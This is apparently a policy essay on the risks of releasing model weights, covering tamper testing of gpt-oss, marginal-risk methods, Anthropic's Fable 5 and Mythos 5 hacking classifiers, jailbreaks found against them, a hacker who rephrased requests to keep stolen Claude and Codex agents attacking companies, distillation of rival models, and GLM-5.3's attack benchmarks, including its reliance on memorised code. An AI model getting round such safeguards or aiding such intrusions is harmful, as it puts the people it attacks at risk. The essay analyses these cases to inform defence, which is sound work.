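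These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025. They are good evidence of what a capable attacker could have done with gpt-oss at the time, though OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release. They are weaker evidence of what later attackers could do, because the weights remain available and training methods and software can improve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data and better tools might have raised the scores.

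The hacking result is also weak evidence about later models, because every developer tries to fix general clumsiness. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released fourteen months later, was good at hacking.

### A filter that made little difference

OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss. It reused an earlier filter for material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

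To measure the effect of cutting biology data from training, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. They trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests. gpt-oss then did about as well as o4-mini in biology, although it should have done worse if the cuts had worked.

In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtering reduced models' scores to chance on the hardest version of the biology test. One likely reason for the difference is that a large model may need to read about a fact only a few times to learn it, so the half of a dataset that remains after filtering may be enough. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on such details, but note that developers often don't publish how much they filtered. Comparing two models that may differ in other ways is also less reliable than training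 the same model with and without the filter.

Wallace and colleagues see one possible consolation, which is that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models because it wanted to know the marginal risk, meaning how much the release would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the usual way of assessing this, in which the comparison can be with closed models or with older technologies such as web search. Their method has six steps:

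1. Name the threat and the people who might carry it out.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also tried the method on two threats. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake intimate images, because a model fine-tuned on a particular person lets people without editing skills make them. They found a low marginal risk from the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. That second finding dates from February 2024, when models were much worse at hacking, and it assumed defenders would continue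 to have better access to the best tools.

Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing marginal risk leaves out the benefits of publishing a model and any dangers that nobody has thought of yet. They don't claim that marginal risk settles whether to publish.

### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

The rebuilding form of the argument rests on the assumption that someone would build an unrestricted version anyway. If that is true, publishing one more unrestricted model does little harm, so the assumption can support releasing weights even though it seems to count against it.

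A release may well add little if people can already download an equivalent model. But if an equivalent won't be available for another eight months, releasing now gives attackers the ability eight months early and takes that time away from defenders. Relying on predictions is also dangerous because they can be partly self-fulfilling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

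Companies reason in a similar way about closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more careful than the rival.

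According to Williams and colleagues, the total risk of misuse stays the same in such a case only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The same doubts apply to publishing weights, since a model from a famous company may reach people who would never have found an equally capable but obscure one.

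### How small steps add up

Suppose that some type of attack kills an average of 100 people a year before open-weight models can help with it. Every developer follows the same rule, which is to publish a model only if it raises expected deaths by no more than 10% over the best open-weight model already available. If each new model uses the whole allowance, expected deaths after n releases are

100 × 1.1ⁿ

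| Release | Deaths a year before it | Deaths a year after it | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 8th | 195 | 214 | 10% | 114% |
| 16th | 418 | 459 | 10% | 359% |
| 24th | 895 | 985 | 10% | 885% |

Four developers who each publish two models a year would reach the 24th release in three years. By then expected deaths would have risen almost tenfold, yet every developer could truthfully say its own model added only 10% and cite the previous release as proof.

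Measuring the increase as a percentage makes this worse, because 10% of a growing number also grows. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends measuring the increase in absolute terms. With a limit of ten extra deaths per release, the total after 24 releases would be 340, which is much better than 985 but still more than three times the original figure.

The example assumes that developers always use the full allowance and that defences never improve, so real risk might grow more slowly or even fall. But developers cannot reliably measure such small steps. Some margins of error in OpenAI's tests were several percentage points wide, so a developer could add a little risk and honestly report no clear increase.

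The choice of baseline can also change the answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model, but no better than DeepSeek's.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach high or critical levels of risk without any clear jump, so they say developers should also consider total risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons with a developer's previous open-weight release as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

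### Fixed baselines and absolute limits

One response is to use a baseline from a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It recommends that developers state which they use, because their policies are inconsistent. In the example above, a developer that compared its model with the original 100 deaths would see at the eighth release that the risk had more than doubled.

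*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates a fixed baseline from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement. This will probably get harder as AI becomes part of ordinary life and there are fewer recent events to study that didn't involve it.

Another reply is to set an absolute limit on risk, whatever the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from older industries, such as American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft maker can't exceed that limit on the grounds that a competitor's planes are just as dangerous.

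AI developers have no comparable record of accidents from which to calculate such odds, so they mostly set limits on what a model can do, such as OpenAI's "High" level. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss was acceptable both because it added little in biology beyond existing open-weight models and because its worst version remained below "High". But they also expected that even small open-weight models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace. Once several have reached it, a new model could add almost nothing to what they can do and still exceed the limit.

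A limit that only one company observes may achieve little. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that one company can publish, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish. The cautious company then gives up the benefits of publishing, and attackers use the other model. An absolute limit therefore works best when every developer able to exceed it observes it.

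### Keeping the weights back at first

In a staged release, a developer first offers the model to selected testers or through its own service, and publishes the weights later. If the testers find a serious problem, the developer can still change the model or cancel the release. For example, vetted security partners tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 before the company published the weights.

Casper and colleagues also describe the option of letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. A developer that plans to publish the weights anyway has little reason to restrict what customers train the model to do, because it wants to see realistic misuse while it can still respond.

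They also discuss letting users run part of the model on their own machines while the developer keeps the rest on its servers. However, attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part, and the constant communication makes the model slower. Another option they discuss is releasing the model in encrypted form, so that it works only with inputs the developer has processed. But current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and the larger gpt-oss model has over 100 billion.

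Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make the final release safer unless the developer uses what it learns. Observing users in the early stages may also miss the worst misuse, because a criminal who knows the weights will be released has a good reason to wait for them.

### How many developers run these tests

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documents for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI's documents reported testing what the model could do after tampering. Six of the ten at least mentioned selecting safer training data, but none mentioned staged release or training for tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may take precautions without reporting them, and their review covers only models released up to October 2025.

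In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI jointly published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before publishing weights. It also cites evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with the model's size. If so, testing only the released version is most misleading for the largest models.

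Tse and colleagues' guidance sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish a model in the green zone if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. They should restrict or stage the release of a model in the yellow zone, and suspend the release of one in the red zone. Tse and colleagues want stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers can't control who uses or modifies an open-weight model.

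This is a significant change from the practice Casper and colleagues found, especially as one of the organisations behind it publishes some of the leading open-weight models. But it is voluntary, and Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. As closed models improve, a model could qualify for those lighter checks even though it is more dangerous than any model available today. The red zone's fixed limits should catch such a model if the developer tests it thoroughly enough to show that it has crossed one.

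## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: keeping the unrestricted version behind access controls

OpenAI built a version of gpt-oss without safeguards to test the worst an attacker might do. In June 2026 another developer, Anthropic, offered customers a version of its own model without the safeguards against hacking. It launched the model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking and other dangerous uses. Only vetted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the version without the hacking safeguards.

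Anthropic was already running Mythos 5, the less restricted version, so nobody had to remove Fable 5's safeguards to create one. But the company did not publish the weights, so an outsider who wanted Mythos 5's hacking skills had to trick Fable 5, get into an approved account, steal the weights or train a copy on the model's answers.

### One model, two versions

In April Anthropic had given selected organisations an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to TechSpot, about 150 organisations took part and reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguard good enough for a public release, yet released a public model of the same class less than three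 months later.

What had changed, Anthropic explained at the launch, was a new set of classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for misuse and stop the main model from answering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the two models, gives the details for hacking:

1. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything suspicious.
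2. A second language model examines the flagged conversations and, taking the probe's result into account, decides whether to block them.

In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told which model answered. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry. Anthropic set them all to be cautious, so they also catch harmless requests, but it expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

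The two versions have the same weights, so Anthropic can choose which safeguards each customer gets. Glasswing members got the model without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version that would answer questions about biology but still refuse to hack. Mythos 5 keeps its ordinary refusal training. In Anthropic's standard test of harmful requests on many subjects, both versions responded safely about 97% of the time.

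One test suggests what the hacking classifiers block. Anthropic gave its models known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of its protections missing, and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

### How hard Fable 5 was to trick

Anthropic expected the classifiers to have flaws but to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, which would give the company time to notice and respond.

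Within hours, the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably make it finish a long one. The institute was still working on this when Fable 5 launched.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. They made about 100,000 attempts, which the company estimates took around 1,000 hours, and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks but none that worked generally. This result is less reassuring than the number of attempts suggests, because the participants attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with similar classifiers. They also couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked, as a real attacker might.

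An automated attacker that could do both got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, and got Opus 4.8, with its usual safeguards, to complete 57%. The classifiers made a large difference, but someone who gave up on Fable 5 could still get a lot of help from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic offered in its place. The design withholds the new model's extra ability but does much less to prevent hacking that older models can already do.

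### What the developer can do after launch

A developer that releases a model's weights can't change the filter in copies people have already downloaded. If it runs the model itself instead, it can keep checking who its users are, monitoring what they do, banning them and updating the safeguard.

Anthropic began keeping all customers' conversations with both models for 30 days, including those of businesses. It promised not to train models on these conversations and to log each time an employee looked at them. The stored conversations are meant to reveal attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless.

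Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, consider this kind of monitoring a notable advantage of closed models. An analyst reviewing an account's history can consider hundreds of requests together and may have an actual attack to compare them with, while a classifier has to judge within moments. The risk of losing an account or being prosecuted may also deter some people. But Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well monitoring worked.

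In September, Anthropic (2026) described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud to weapons development. With one exception, the misuse involved its weaker models, not Fable or the Mythos class. That is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 had been available for only part of the period, and the company could count only the misuse it had noticed.

A developer can also repair a safeguard for every user at once, or withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic had to do both within weeks.

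### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

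According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the order was meant to keep the technology away from all foreign nationals. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The company believed the order was prompted by a report that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If so, the government presumably feared that foreign hackers would use the public version to get abilities reserved for vetted defenders.

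The report came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. One of these was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that any foreign hacker could already download.

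The bypass therefore seems to have added almost no marginal risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and officials may have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what else the bypass could unlock. Either way, nationality was a poor basis for deciding who could have access. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, while the order took Mythos 5 away from foreign organisations that were using it for defence. In practice, American defenders lost it too.

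Anthropic objected that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over such jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

Over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the government had lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

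Anthropic controlled access to its model, so it could withdraw the model within hours and release it again with a better safeguard, which Stability AI could not do with Stable Diffusion. That control also lets a government cut off every legitimate user in an evening over a weakness that may be minor.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Its draft rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker would need to use them, and how easily others could find them. The Amazon bypass would presumably score low on the first criterion.

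### A hacker with someone else's Claude

Access control depends on the user being the person the developer approved. A case from earlier in 2026 suggests that this can easily fail.

In June, the owner of a hacked server found that an intruder had been using it to attack other people. The intruder had left behind the complete records of more than 1,000 sessions with two closed AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The owner gave the records to security researchers, who published their analysis in OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The records documented break-ins at 14 or more companies.

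The hacker got Claude by breaking into a web developer's server in February and copying everything on it, including a working installation of Claude. He kept other stolen copies in an archive, so this was probably his usual method. His requests would presumably have looked as if they came from the developer, in which case a ban would have affected one of his victims.

The attacker wasn't an expert. His instructions were often as vague as "recon this", and Claude worked out the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name. The records don't show whether he made any money.

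In all those sessions, Claude flagged nine violations of its usage policy and Codex flagged one. The hacker told the agents he was a security professional whose clients had authorised the attacks, and when one of them objected, he usually rephrased the request and carried on. The researchers also ran into several blocks while using Claude to build a tool for reading his records.

He was using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were at least a generation old by then and had nothing like Fable 5's classifiers. Fable 5 would probably have blocked much of what he asked for, because its classifiers cover hacking requests even when the user may have a good reason. The case is better evidence of how people misuse ordinary closed models than of how secure the new design is.

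He was not unusual. Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, collected many such records that attackers had exposed by mistake. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that the records came from hackers of all skill levels, who mostly used closed models and easily got past the safeguards. The preference for closed models may partly reflect the search method, because Talos looked for records that cloud-based tools leave behind.

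### Why the request does not reveal the purpose

The safeguards were in place in the OALABS case, and nobody had removed them or rebuilt a model without them. They mostly did not block the requests, because a security firm testing a client's network asks for the same things as a criminal attacking it. The researchers remark that often the only difference between the two is who pays for the report.

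Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a separate problem from the removal of safeguards. They claim that even a safeguard nobody could remove would fail to stop a lot of misuse, because whether an answer does harm usually depends on facts the model doesn't have.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to lure them to a malicious website. The email may say only that a deadline is near and ask the recipient to open a link. Nothing in that text is harmful, and the person who asks a model to write it need not mention where the link leads. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would make it useless to many honest people. The better defences are outside the model, such as scanners that check incoming mail and lists of dangerous websites.

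They allow a few exceptions for content that is bad however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first included fake intimate images of adults, but dropped that exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person shown has consented. A developer can still have its model refuse all nudity, which they think is an acceptable loss, unlike refusing all emails.

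Fable 5's classifiers involve the same kind of trade-off for hacking. They do little to distinguish defenders from criminals, and block both. Anthropic then restores the ability to organisations whose purpose it has checked by other means. This vetting supplies some of the context the model lacks, which is a reason to think Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a stronger objection to built-in safeguards than to access control.

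The hacking case still counts somewhat against access control. An approved organisation can have a dishonest employee or a hacked computer, and the model would be no more able to detect this than Claude was to tell who was using the web developer's copy. Monitoring may help. The hacker eventually asked how much ransom his victims' data might fetch, and the agents raised most of their objections at that stage. Anyone who read that request alongside the earlier ones would have had little doubt about what he was doing.

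Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that the hacker could now do the same work with an open-weight model on his own computer. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is an unwinnable battle, so governments should concentrate on making computer systems more secure. This seems right for the routine hacking in the OALABS records. It is less convincing for the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, because delaying criminals' access to them by even a few months gives defenders time to fix flaws with the better model.

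### Stolen weights

Access control works only as long as nobody steals the weights. The probe and the classifier are separate from the model, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would get the model without them, which is Mythos 5. The only safeguard left would be the refusal training, which would probably be as cheap to remove as Llama's.

In the system card, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority, and it was still developing its protections.

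Theft of the weights may do less harm than publishing them. A government that stole them would have good reasons to keep them to itself, so few people might have the unrestricted model. That would greatly reduce the risk of ordinary cybercrime, but it would help less in biology, where a single user could be enough to cause serious harm. If the thief leaked the weights, or somebody stole them again, the result would be the same as an open release.

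### Copying a model through its answers

Access control does not stop a rival from training its own model, and the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were only weeks or months away. The closed model may even help the rival, because any answer it gives could be used as training data. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor who distills someone else's model gets some of its ability without access to its weights, and need not copy its safeguards.

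Two of Fable 5's classifiers target this kind of rebuilding. One checks for signs of distillation, and the other for requests to help develop leading language models. Anthropic said it added both partly because it worried that other developers might release powerful models without adequate safeguards.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, which it had announced six days earlier. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" to distill American models on a large scale, Quartz (2026) reported. He did not explain how the government knew, according to CyberScoop. The administration added that it did not oppose open-weight models or ordinary distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

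Moonshot had not responded to the accusation when Park (2026) wrote about it a few days later in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and argued that distillation is common in both China and the United States. According to DW, the ministry said the accusation had no factual basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

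The dates leave room for doubt. Because of the Commerce Department's order, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. That is too little time for Moonshot to have used Fable's answers in most of the work on such a large model, though it could have added them in the last stage of training.

Anthropic had made a more detailed allegation in February, when it reported more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to Moonshot, made through hundreds of fake accounts. These exchanges took place before Fable 5 existed, so they don't prove the later allegation. But if Anthropic identified the source correctly, they show that a determined company can get around account bans for long enough to collect a great deal of material.

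Classifiers may still limit what a copy learns. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models on general tests but was much worse at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the difference, since Anthropic's classifiers would have kept advanced hacking out of the answers Moonshot collected. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that Moonshot had not yet put much effort into hacking. Either way, the weakness was temporary, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking by October.

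## GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: comparable open models arrive months later

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. If the rebuilding form of the argument is right, somebody else should soon have published a model that could do the same. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, released three strong open-weight models that summer. The last of them, GLM-5.3, came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks on browsers, less than five months after Anthropic announced its model. It is much less clear how much harm followed.

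### Three releases in one summer

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the US government's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model yet. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

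Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. The model was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but well below the best closed models.

GLM-5.3 followed in mid-August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai made it entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, including practice at finding security flaws. In Z.ai's own tests, its score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Mythos 5 scored 78%. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

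Z.ai therefore doubled this ability in only two months, without a new base model. Anyone else who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have tried the same, but they would have needed a lot of computing power and many practice tasks. An open release can let people remove a safeguard, and it can also make rebuilding cheaper because developers can start from the published weights.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese developer had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. Z.ai also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But the company acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified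 the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

### What a developer cannot undo

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that developers permanently lose options such as monitoring users and withdrawing the model once they publish its weights. Z.ai can still remove GLM-5.3 from its own service or publish a safer successor, but neither step changes the copies that other people hold.

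This makes the two possible mistakes unequal. If a developer holds back a harmless model, people miss its benefits in the meantime, but the developer can publish it later. A developer that publishes a dangerous model can't correct the mistake. That is a reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, though only if waiting is likely to produce better evidence.

Permanence also has advantages. AISI points out that nobody can change or withdraw an open-weight model that a business depends on. Security teams that were using Mythos 5 in June lost it overnight, which could not have happened with a model on their own machines. Axios also reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models, because safeguards had stopped leading American models from helping.

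### How the testers measured the gap

In July, AISI measured the capability gap between open-weight and closed models. It used two kinds of test to match each open-weight model to a closed model that performed similarly, then counted the months between their release dates.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking some cryptography. Their difficulty ranged from suitable for a technically minded novice to suitable for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

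The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

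AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. It also noted that GLM-5.2 was cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5.

UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. On the same simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. They also tested it on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result an attacker can get, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

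These averages make Kimi K3 look a little safer than it is. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker can try more than once. If its true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, since the estimate is based on a single success. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-run network, a failed first attempt might alert somebody who could stop the next one.

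### Why the estimates differ

In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate uses a combined score for hacking ability, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The gap in general ability is smaller. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. Most recently, AISI found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the same model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one AISI tried.

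| Who measured it | Open-weight model | What they tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tests | About 4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking score | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 months |
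| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated attacks | About 5 months |

(The CAISI figure and the last AISI figure come from the release dates of the models they compared, using the date of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.)

Some of the disagreement comes from what the testers measured. Open-weight models seem closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long ones, and closer in general ability than in hacking.

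Some of the disagreement between Epoch and AISI may come from when they started counting. AISI's July figures run from one release date to another. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write that Epoch found GLM-5.3 to match the best closed models of six to seven months ago, which suggests that Epoch counted back from October. GLM-5.3 had been out for two months by then. If Epoch did count that way, counting from the model's launch instead would give a gap of four to five months, and most of the disagreement would disappear. A gap measured up to today grows every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, then drops suddenly.

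The estimates also depend on which closed models count as the frontier. In the joint test of Kimi K3, CAISI and AISI switched off the outside safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. That is the right comparison for judging how fast developers are catching up, but criminals can't normally use those models with the safeguards off. For an attacker who needs reliable help, the best available model may already be open-weight, even if its measured ability is months behind.

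### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 later provided some evidence on that question.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview at building working attacks on a browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times in 410 attempts, or about one in eight, and Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times. The researchers also tried simple ways of getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but acknowledged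 that it could also help defenders.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had another reason to welcome this result. It had justified restricting Mythos Preview by predicting that similar models would soon spread, and GLM-5.3 made that prediction look right. The comparison of safeguards also favours closed models, whose filters users can't switch off.

Other testers, however, broadly agree with Anthropic. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security firm Irregular gave the published version of the model 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. It refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do better. GLM-5.3 is still far from reliable at such attacks, but its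 safeguards clearly did little to prevent them.

Irregular also found that some high scores may be misleading. When asked to find flaws that the testers had planted in public software, GLM-5.3 often used its memory of the original code, which contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined. That memory wouldn't help an attacker with a company's private software, which the model has never seen. But Irregular saw that closed models also relied on memory, so this probably inflates all the models' scores more than it distorts the comparison between open and closed ones.

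These results support the rebuilding form of the argument. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at one of the abilities that had most worried Anthropic, and its safeguards were too weak to matter. Access controls delayed the spread of that ability by less than five months. However, GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos 5, which was by then the better measure of what vetted defenders could use.

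### Whether the harm arrived

In April, some people expected the public release of a model like Mythos Preview to be catastrophic. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. The release of GLM-5.3 tested these predictions.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in early October that the predictions were failing. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, there would have been more security incidents, but the world would have been more or less fine.

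Later that month companies and researchers disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including one called PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a service that programmers use to store and share code. People began calling it "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals after a suspected theft.

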